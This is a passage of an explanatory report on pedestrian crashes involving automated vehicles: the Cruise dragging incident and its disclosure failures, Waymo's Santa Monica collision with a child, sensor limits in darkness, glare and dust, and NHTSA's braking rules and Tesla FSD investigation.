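Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that stopping from this speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Some drivers would have noticed the Nissan hitting her and braked, but glare or the windscreen pillar might have kept others from seeing it.

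These times add up to between 3.1 and 4.2 seconds, and the Nissan hit the woman only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. But comparing those figures is too pessimistic, because a braking car covers less ground each second than one at constant speed. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 m from where it later hit her. A driver who started braking 2 seconds after the first collision would have travelled about 16 m before braking and between 4 and 5 m while braking, stopping nearly 3 m short of her. A driver who took longer than about 2.3 seconds to respond would not have stopped in time. Exponent's conclusion is therefore sound for a typical driver but not for a quick one who saw the first collision. Even a quick driver would have had too little time if they had begun to respond only when the woman separated from the Nissan, 1.17 seconds before the second impact.

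Software can respond faster than a person. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when it was 6.55 m away. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², it would have needed 4.8 m to stop, leaving about 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take effect. But that was the moment she landed in the lane, so the software would have had no time to confirm what it had detected. With the same braking rate and brake delay, a command half a second before impact would still have cut the impact speed to about 13 mph.

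Exponent also stated that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, which put the Cruise car about 23 m away at that moment and its stopping distance at only about 8 m, including a half-second delay. Cruise went further in its public summary, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her". That is fair only if the software could not be expected to react before she entered the car's lane. But the car's camera had recorded the first collision, and Exponent listed the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

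### How the software lost her under the car

After a collision, Cruise's software used the object's tracked position just before impact to determine which side of the car had made contact. By then the woman was so low and so close that the lidars used for this tracking could detect only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

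The car's own bodywork creates such blind zones. The published reports do not give the relevant dimensions, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a lidar is mounted 2 m above the road and 2 m behind the front edge of a bonnet that is 1 m high. Its lowest clear line of sight passes over that edge and reaches the road 2 m further ahead. A person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, disappears below that line within 1.4 m of the bumper. At 18.6 mph, the car covers that distance in 0.17 seconds, so the track is least reliable when the software must use it to locate the impact.

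The cameras had a better view, and the wide-angle left camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Detectors learn mostly from images that show more of a person, which may be why the software did not recognize two legs beside a wheel as a pedestrian.

In Tempe, changes in the pedestrian's classification had disrupted the prediction of her path. In San Francisco, the wrong classification made no difference after the impact because, as Exponent pointed out, the software applied the same collision rules to every object that was not a motor vehicle. It treated the pedestrian as a vulnerable road user but got her location wrong.

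Other sensors also registered her indirectly. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her, and a wheel later spun because her body resisted the car's motion. The rear wheels then turned at different speeds, which the software treated as a vehicle fault, and 5.8 seconds after the impact it began to stop the car. Without that fault response, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a place to pull over. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the car took another 3 seconds to stop, which fits Cruise's description of a gradual stop.

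### The rule that moved the car

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose its response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software could have the car stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. In this case it mistook the collision for a side impact, rated it as less severe and had the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

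Such a manoeuvre is meant to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one with the lowest possible risk.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise was also under pressure to keep its cars out of the way. In August 2023 some had frozen at intersections or obstructed emergency crews, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Koopman suggests that such criticism could have influenced the design, though the published reports do not establish that it did.

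The pull-over rule is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. Let p be the probability that somebody is, H the harm of moving in that case, and B the benefit of clearing the lane when nobody is there. Moving is the better choice on average only if

p < B / (B + H)

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as briefly blocking the lane, the car should move only when the probability of dragging someone is below about 0.1%. The real probability was far higher, because the software had just recorded a collision with a possible pedestrian and was not reliably tracking where that pedestrian was. But the software's rule for deciding whether to move used a single estimate of the impact's location and did not account for the chance that it was wrong.

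A second error, this one in the map, was needed to set the car moving. The car was already in the outermost traffic lane, beside a bike lane, which met the pull-over rule's location requirement. But the map mislabelled that lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and looked for another further along. Exponent treats the misjudged impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. By its account, a correct map would apparently have kept the car in place even though the software had misjudged the impact.

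Remote assistance staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until the position of every nearby vulnerable road user is clear. Waiting would have kept the car in the lane for only a few more seconds, but it would not have guaranteed the right decision. According to an internal review, one remote worker saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and heard bumps, yet the remote team labelled the event a minor collision. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and investigated before driving on.

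### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, including some who were about to brief government officials. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, the car's movement after the first stop was the "biggest issue".

Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions. In its meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, a poor internet connection interrupted or may have interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. A NHTSA official asked whether the car's sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian, and Cruise's engineer answered yes. The side camera had recorded her legs, but the software had not recognised them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. Its written reports to the agency one day and ten days after the crash left out the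 dragging, although the rules required details of what happened after a crash.

The DMV maintained that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff at that meeting recalled playing the full version, but one disagreed, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, after its leaders had learned otherwise.

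Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and hostility towards regulators. The firm interviewed only Cruise's staff and contractors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present the company as favourably as possible.

### Suspension, recall and closure

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve its detection of people close to or under a car. The chief executive called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify a shutdown. The cars stayed on the road for three more weeks. After the bus crash earlier that year, Cruise had updated its fleet within two days.

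NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, based on this crash and three other incidents. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because the car's behaviour raised doubts about how the fleet would respond to other incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which underplays the doubts about the car's behaviour. Still, fuller disclosure might have led to a milder penalty, since the DMV had settled for a smaller fleet after the August incidents.

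Cruise paused its driverless cars nationwide on 26 October and recalled the software in all 950 of them on 2 November. The recall addressed only the perception failure and the pull-over it triggered. Cruise reported that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then, so the chance of at least one such crash would have been between 5% and 39% at those rates. One crash is consistent with the estimate, but fits a rate of one per 10 million miles better.

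The disclosure failure had its own consequences. The chief executive resigned, Cruise dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The layoffs also partly reflected the loss of the driverless business, which resulted from both the crash and the disclosure failure. In 2024 Cruise accepted three penalties, all for its disclosures rather than its car's driving: $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine. It also admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators.

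Cruise never regained its driverless permit in California. General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi service. NHTSA closed its pedestrian investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian, but NHTSA did not say whether earlier braking could have prevented any of the collisions.

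In 2023 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit unless the company agreed to a lesser measure. Since April 2026, according to the California State Assembly, it has also been able to order a company to shrink its fleet, restrict where and when its cars operate, or require a person on board. General Motors still uses Cruise's technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for private cars.

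## The child struck by a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, 2026

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo says that its Level 4 system detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. If so, the crash differs from Uber's in Tempe, where the software misclassified a pedestrian for seconds, and Cruise's in San Francisco, where it lost track of one. The main dispute is whether the car should have been going 17 mph past a line of vehicles that could hide a child, outside a school at drop-off time.

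### What happened on 24th Street

The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the most detailed public account. At about 8:30 a.m., the car dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school on Pearl Street. It then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with no one inside. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

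Five southbound vehicles were queuing to the Waymo car's left on 24th Street, at the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the last one through its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo car. She went to the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV stopped ahead. The Suburban stood between her and the approaching car. The Waymo car hit her near its front-right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

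The accounts differ on the vehicle that hid her. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) mentions "a tall SUV" that had stopped. The company's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), places the SUV in the opposing lane, where other vehicles had also stopped. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it called the vehicle a "double parked SUV". The NTSB described a queue, and its account is probably the most reliable because the board used video from the car and from a school surveillance camera. A vehicle waiting in a traffic lane while children get out can easily look double-parked.

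A child stepping out is more predictable if the SUV was double-parked, because a double-parked SUV outside a school suggests that somebody is getting in or out, whereas people seldom step out of a queue at a stop sign. But NHTSA also noted several double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard in the area, which gave the car other signs that children might be crossing.

Police said the girl crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). They also said first responders reported no injuries, while Waymo told NHTSA that she had minor ones. The fire department examined and released her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026).

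The car stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The Cruise car in San Francisco had started to pull over before its remote staff connected.

### The last second before impact

Waymo has given the car's speed before braking and at impact. With an assumed braking rate of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the two speeds show how far the car braked before it hit her:

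d = (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a

Here v₁ is 7.6 m/s (17 mph) and v₂ is 2.7 m/s (6 mph), so the car braked for about 3.2 m, which took 0.6 seconds. It needed 3.6 m to stop, less than half a metre more, so braking 0.06 seconds earlier would have been enough to stop in time.

Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published when the girl came into view, so the software's reaction time can only be roughly estimated from the point of impact. If the car passed 1.3 m from the side of the Suburban, she covered about 3 m between emerging and reaching the right headlight. At 3 m/s, a moderate run for a child, that would have taken about one second. Subtracting the 0.6 seconds of braking leaves 0.4 seconds for the software to detect her and for the brakes to take effect. The car would have been about 6.2 m away when she appeared.

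If she was moving at 2.5 m/s instead, she was in view for 1.2 seconds and the response took about 0.6 seconds. Either response time would be quick and consistent with Waymo's claim of immediate detection. But the impact speed comes only from Waymo, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not include one.

### The attentive driver in Waymo's comparison

Waymo also claimed, citing its "peer-reviewed model", that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

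Waymo did not name the model in its statement, but it was probably NIEON, which the company's researchers developed as a benchmark for its software. NIEON stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict" and represents a sober driver who never looks away from the developing hazard. Because real drivers sometimes look away, the benchmark is stricter than average human performance.

In the model, the driver expects other road users to carry on as they are, and begins to respond once enough evidence contradicts that expectation. The reaction time therefore varies with how quickly the evidence builds up. The driver responds later to a car ahead that slows gradually than to a child who runs out from behind an SUV, because the child's appearance contradicts the expectation almost at once. Waymo's researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of human drivers in real crashes and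 near-crashes. The model then adds an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking, to calculate whether and how fast the driver would have hit the other road user.

Waymo's statement does not give the reaction time, braking rate or approach speed it used for the model driver in Santa Monica, but the published speeds limit the possible values. If the model driver also approached at 17 mph and braked at 8 m/s², slowing to 14 mph would take about 1.2 m, while the Waymo car needed 3.2 m to slow to its lower impact speed. The driver would have started braking 2 m closer to the girl, or 0.26 seconds later, regardless of how fast she ran. If the driver braked at only 6 m/s², the delay would shrink to about 0.2 seconds.

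By the estimate above, the attentive driver would have started braking about 0.66 seconds after the girl appeared. That is fast for a person; Exponent assumed 2 to 3 seconds in its analysis of the Cruise crash, which happened at night. A driver in Santa Monica who took more than about 0.8 seconds would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph. The 14 mph figure therefore looks reasonable, and perhaps generous to human drivers, if the question is who would have braked sooner from 17 mph.

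Peer review gives the claim only limited support. Reviewers can assess whether a paper's method is sound and fits its data, but they don't check the inputs a company later chooses for a particular crash. Those inputs matter here, because changing the assumed reaction time by a tenth of a second would change the driver's impact speed by 2 mph or more. The NTSB has video from the car, which could help it check the claim.

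### Whether the car should have been slower

The comparison appears to hold the approach speed fixed, so it cannot show whether that speed was right. The table below varies the approach speed, assuming that the girl appears 6.2 m ahead and that both the software and the driver brake at 8 m/s².

| Approach speed | Software, braking after 0.4 s | Attentive driver, braking after 0.66 s |
|---|---|---|
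| 12 mph | Stops 2.3 m short | Stops 0.8 m short |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.7 m short | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 25 mph | Hits her at 22 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |

At 12 mph, a car needs 1.8 m to stop once braking begins, and it travels less far before braking than a faster car does. A human driver approaching at 12 mph would have avoided the girl despite reacting more slowly than the software. The Waymo car would have avoided her if it had been driving 2 mph slower. These results depend on the estimated distance, but if the girl ran at the slower speed of 2.5 m/s, the software would still have stopped in time from 15 mph.

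Waymo's comparison is therefore a fair test of the software's reactions, but it leaves out the choice of speed, which mattered at least as much. A cautious parent who knows the street might drive very slowly past the queue, but many drivers would have gone faster than 17 mph. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, who said that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. The last row of the table supports his point about severity. A comparison with typical drivers on that street would need their speeds as well as their reaction times. One crash cannot establish how often Waymo's cars injure pedestrians.

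The car was traveling 8 mph below the 25 mph limit of the school zone where the crash happened. But a zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, so Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash.

That is possible but does not follow from the published figures. If the girl appeared when the car was 6.2 m from her, the car had travelled about 6 m beyond the end of the 15 mph zone. Going from 15 to 17 mph in that distance would have required a gentle acceleration of about 1.1 m/s². The car had also just turned a corner, so it was probably gaining speed. Its data would show its speed when it left the slower zone, but the NTSB has not published that figure.

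Even if the car obeyed both limits, accelerating as soon as the limit rose may have been a poor choice, because the queue of cars and the children extended past the boundary. A speed limit is a maximum for ordinary conditions, and drivers are expected to go slower when their view is poor.

### How planners allow for people they cannot see

No detector can find a child completely hidden by an SUV, but software can work out which areas are hidden from its sensors by tracing each line of sight until it meets an object. It can then assume there is a pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area and choose a speed that would still be safe if one stepped out.

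Suppose the car passes the hiding vehicle with a gap s between them, and the imagined pedestrian moves towards the car's path at speed u. She reaches it after s/u seconds. If she appears at a distance D ahead of a car travelling at speed v, the car can avoid her in two ways. It can stop before it gets to her, which requires

D ≥ vt + v²/2a

where t is the response time and a the braking rate. Or its front can pass her before she enters its path, which requires

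D ≤ vs/u

Between these two distances lies a stretch of road where the car can do neither. At 17 mph, with the values used above, it runs from 3.3 m to 6.7 m, and the estimated 6.2 m in Santa Monica falls inside it. At 12 mph it runs from 2.3 m to 3.9 m, so it is about half as long. The stretch disappears when

v ≤ 2a(s/u − t)

This limit is simplified, because a pedestrian can also run into the side of a car that has partly passed her. It is about 17 mph for a child walking at 1.5 m/s, but only about 1 mph for one running at 3 m/s, because she crosses the 1.3 m gap almost as fast as the software can respond. Planners cannot guard against the worst case everywhere, because a car that kept to 1 mph beside every parked vehicle would barely move through a city.

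If the car moves half a metre further from the queue, the limit for the running child rises from 1 mph to 7 mph. A narrow street may not have room for this, and moving over brings the car closer to the opposite kerb, where other children may be standing.

A planner can estimate how likely somebody is to emerge, instead of assuming the worst, and slow down more where the chance is higher. On an empty road at night, the risk from a parked van might be acceptable. At 8:30 a.m. outside a school, seeing children and a crossing guard is good reason to assume that more children are hidden. Slowing from 17 mph to 12 mph along 100 m of road there adds only 5 to 6 seconds to the trip.

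Such a planner needs a reliable estimate of how often people emerge from hidden areas. This rarely happens in recorded driving, and a single estimate for all parked cars would be too high for most streets and too low outside a school. Waymo's 2022 research on occupancy flow, which also covered road users hidden from view, offers one way to learn these probabilities. Waymo did not say in its statement on the crash whether the car's software had predicted that someone might emerge, or whether it had already slowed the car because of the queue.

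Sensors outside the car could remove some of the uncertainty, as roadside sensors did in the truck simulation by Xie and colleagues. The school in Santa Monica already had a camera recording the street. A similar camera connected to passing cars might have warned them of the child between two vehicles, if it had a view of the gap and software that recognised her quickly enough. Only about a second passed between her appearance and the impact, so a warning even half a second earlier would have given the car ample room to stop.

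### The two federal investigations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining what the car did after the impact and how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to posted speed limits.

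The agency later asked Waymo how it maps school zones and sets speeds in them, and how its cars detect children and groups of children. It also requested video of the crash alongside the software's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, and details of any related design changes made in the past three years or planned for the next 120 days. The public version of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers.

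The NTSB is investigating separately to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. In September 2026 its page on the crash still listed all aspects as under investigation. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a later article about a separate inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mentioned NHTSA's Santa Monica inquiry but reported no outcome.

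## Pedestrians in darkness, glare and dust

Darkness, low sun, fog and dust hide people mainly from cameras, whereas the SUV in Santa Monica hid a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. Both automatic emergency braking (AEB) and Tesla's FSD rely heavily on cameras. In nighttime track tests, some cars with AEB have hit dummies in reflective clothing without slowing. Crashes have revealed FSD's trouble with glare and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023.

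### What a camera loses

Each pixel in a camera counts the photons it detects during an exposure, and the count varies randomly by about its square root. If a pixel showing the road counts 1,000 photons and one showing a pedestrian's dark coat counts 500, the random error in the difference is √(1,000 + 500), or about 39. The difference of 500 between the road and the coat is then about 13 times the random error.

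With a hundredth of the light, the counts fall to 10 and 5, and the coat stands out by only 1.3 times the noise. Averaging over many pixels reduces the noise, but a distant pedestrian covers few of them. A longer exposure gathers more light but blurs anything that moves.

The light a pedestrian receives from a car's headlights is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car needs about 14.5 m to stop from 25 mph and 39 m from 45 mph. A pedestrian at 39 m receives about a seventh of the light that one at 14.5 m does, and the downward tilt of dipped beams reduces this further.

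Low sun gives the camera too much light. Pixels facing the sun saturate and stop recording differences in brightness, while light scattered by the lens and a dirty windscreen spreads over the rest of the image. If this stray light adds 20,000 to both counts in the example, the difference is still 500, but the noise rises to about 204, so the coat stands out by only 2.5 times the noise.

Fog and dust scatter light on its way from the pedestrian to the camera and replace it with a grey or brown haze. The remaining contrast at distance d is roughly

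C = C₀ e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β measures how strongly the air scatters light. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with 100 m visibility, a person 50 m away keeps 22% of their contrast and a person 80 m away keeps 9%. Dust behaves similarly but can be patchier, so a car may drive from clear air into a thick plume within a second.

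### What the other sensors add

Lidar does not depend on outside light, but fog weakens its pulse on the way out and again on the way back. In fog with 100 m visibility, the echo from a person 50 m away has 5% of its clear-air strength, and at 80 m it has less than 1%. Fog droplets and dust also reflect the pulse, and software must filter out those echoes without removing the person's.

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog and dust with little loss. But a person reflects much less radar energy than a car, and the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance. Someone crossing the road also shows almost no Doppler speed, like the trailers that Autopilot missed. An ordinary radar may therefore detect something ahead without giving the software enough detail to tell a pedestrian from a signpost.

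Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off. A warm pedestrian stands out against a cool road in total darkness, and oncoming headlights barely affect the image. But the contrast can vanish when the road surface is about as warm as skin, as on a summer evening in the desert. Thick fog also weakens the signal. Ordinary glass blocks the infrared wavelengths these cameras detect, so engineers can't mount them behind the windscreen with the other cameras.

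### Braking tests at night

In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested the pedestrian automatic emergency braking of four sedans: a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. In daylight at 20 mph, the cars hit an adult dummy crossing the road in 60% of runs and a child dummy darting out from between parked cars in 89%. AAA found the systems ineffective at night.

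Crash records show a similar gap between day and night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* that pedestrian automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27% but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night, so AEB probably prevents a smaller share of deaths than of crashes.

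In tests published in January 2025, IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing their path. The dummy wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips arranged like those on road workers' clothes. IIHS ran the tests with no road lighting, with 10 lux at the crosswalk, and with the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends.

| Car | Runs in which it hit the dummy | Response to reflective clothing |
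|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 84% | Hit the dummy every time in the jacket or the strips, and never slowed for the strips |
| Mazda CX-5 | 88% | Hit the dummy every time in the strips, without slowing |
| Subaru Forester | One run | Hit the dummy once, when it wore reflective clothing |

Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* gives the collision rates, and Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025) gives the breakdown by clothing.

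Reflective strips are a more likely cause of these failures than a shortage of light, because they change what a person looks like. Reflective material sends headlight beams straight back, so the strips can overexpose while the body around them stays dark, leaving a few bright bars in the image. A human driver can recognise a walking person from bars that move with the arms and legs, but a detector trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes may not. Its designers may also have trained it to ignore bright reflections from signs and posts. A shortage of light does not explain the failures, since a car at 25 mph can stop within the well-lit part of its headlight beams and the strips return more light than any of the other clothing.

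IIHS's standard test would not have revealed the fault, because its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Carrier Management reported that the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's earlier night evaluation, one grade below the Forester's "superior". IIHS has since put more emphasis on night performance and rates the 2025 CR-V "acceptable" for pedestrian crash prevention, the second-highest of four grades. That rating alone does not show whether the car now brakes for a road worker wearing reflective strips.

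### The delayed US rule

Federal law will eventually require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark. NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in May 2024 and amended it that November. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires forward collision warning, AEB and pedestrian AEB on all new light vehicles. The standard includes pedestrian tests in daylight and darkness, and requires the system to intervene for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, has asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

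On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, describes the change as an extension, but the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

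NHTSA based the proposal partly on preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). US manufacturers must certify their own vehicles before selling them, and Land Line quotes the agency's concern that the current deadline could therefore keep some vehicles off the market.

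Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary. It found the proposal "particularly confounding" when the Department of Transportation is also speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Robotaxis can carry sensors too expensive for ordinary cars, so the two technologies are less alike than the group implies. But the objection is persuasive where pedestrians are concerned, because the agency's finding that new cars brake poorly in the dark is also the best argument for a standard that makes carmakers fix the problem.

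The proposal would also set out how to check that an AEB system can detect its own malfunctions and alert the driver, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. It is easier for a system to recognise a broken sensor than to recognise that a working camera cannot see through glare. NHTSA has been investigating the latter problem at Tesla.

### The death in Arizona and the investigation of FSD

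On 28 November 2023 a Tesla Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian near Rimrock, Arizona, while driving into low sun. FSD, a Level 2 system, was on. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 because of this death and three Model 3 crashes, all in reduced visibility.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts replacing radar and cameras with cameras alone, and introduces software to detect when their view is degraded |
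| 28 November 2023 | The pedestrian dies in Arizona |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the detection software |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |

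The engineering analysis covers nine crashes, including the fatal one and one that caused an injury, and NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. FSD allegedly fails to recognise when its view is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that Tesla's responses revealed further similar crashes, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Most of the evidence concerns vehicles, but a pedestrian is smaller and fainter in the image than a car, so the same loss of contrast would hide a pedestrian sooner.

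Tesla told the agency that its updated software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Even if that is correct, the update would not have affected the other six. Tesla also described gaps in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes these may have led to under-reporting. Nine is therefore a minimum, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far FSD has driven in fog, dust and glare.

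The investigation largely excludes ordinary darkness and rain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights and wipers can deal with general darkness and rain. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for answering eight of the 24 requests to 23 September. After an engineering analysis, the agency can close the case or press for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash that October, describes the investigation as continuing.

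### Whether the system knows that it cannot see

Driving software looks for objects and also judges whether its view is degraded, which is called degradation detection. When it detects no pedestrian in a camera image, the road may be empty or glare may be hiding someone, and the list of detected objects is the same in both cases. The software can look for signs of a degraded view, such as a large area of saturated pixels, lane markings that fade out too close to the car, or a tracked vehicle that disappears without leaving the lane. It then has to decide whether the view is bad enough to warn the driver, slow down or hand over control.

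A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond at 65 mph travels 73 m before braking and another 60 m while braking firmly. The driver therefore needs a warning 133 m before an obstacle, which is about 4.6 seconds away at that speed. If the software has already slowed the car to 45 mph because the view is poor, the required warning distance falls to 79 m.

However, drivers learn to ignore frequent warnings. Suppose the view is badly degraded for 1% of driving time, and the software detects 90% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 2% of clear ones. In 10,000 minutes, it would give 90 correct warnings and 198 false ones. With a stricter threshold, it might detect only 60% of degraded minutes but raise false alarms in just 0.2% of clear ones. It would then give 60 correct warnings and about 20 false ones, but miss 40 degraded minutes instead of 10.

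To look for this trade-off in Tesla's records, NHTSA asked for the number of correct and false detections by two versions of the software, the thresholds each used, and any loss of true detections that resulted from efforts to reduce false braking. It also asked why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime may annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen can miss it.

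Even a timely warning is of limited use in low sun, because the driver looks through the same windscreen in the same direction as the camera. People can lower a visor or move their heads, but they may not see a pedestrian much sooner than the software detects one. Slowing down helps whether the driver or the system brakes. A Level 4 system has no driver to warn, so it must slow down or stop by itself.

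Tesla says it has reduced the underlying problem with "direct photon counting", which it described in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the raw pixel counts before any processing for human viewers. This could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards. But it cannot restore detail in pixels that have filled up, remove the noise that stray sunlight adds, or recover light that fog or dust has scattered away. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and a list of the cars that have the feature.

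In November 2026 Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD, claiming better speed control in bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), also describe less strict driver monitoring in the faster driving profiles. With less monitoring, it is more important that the software detects when its view is poor and alerts the driver.

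### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

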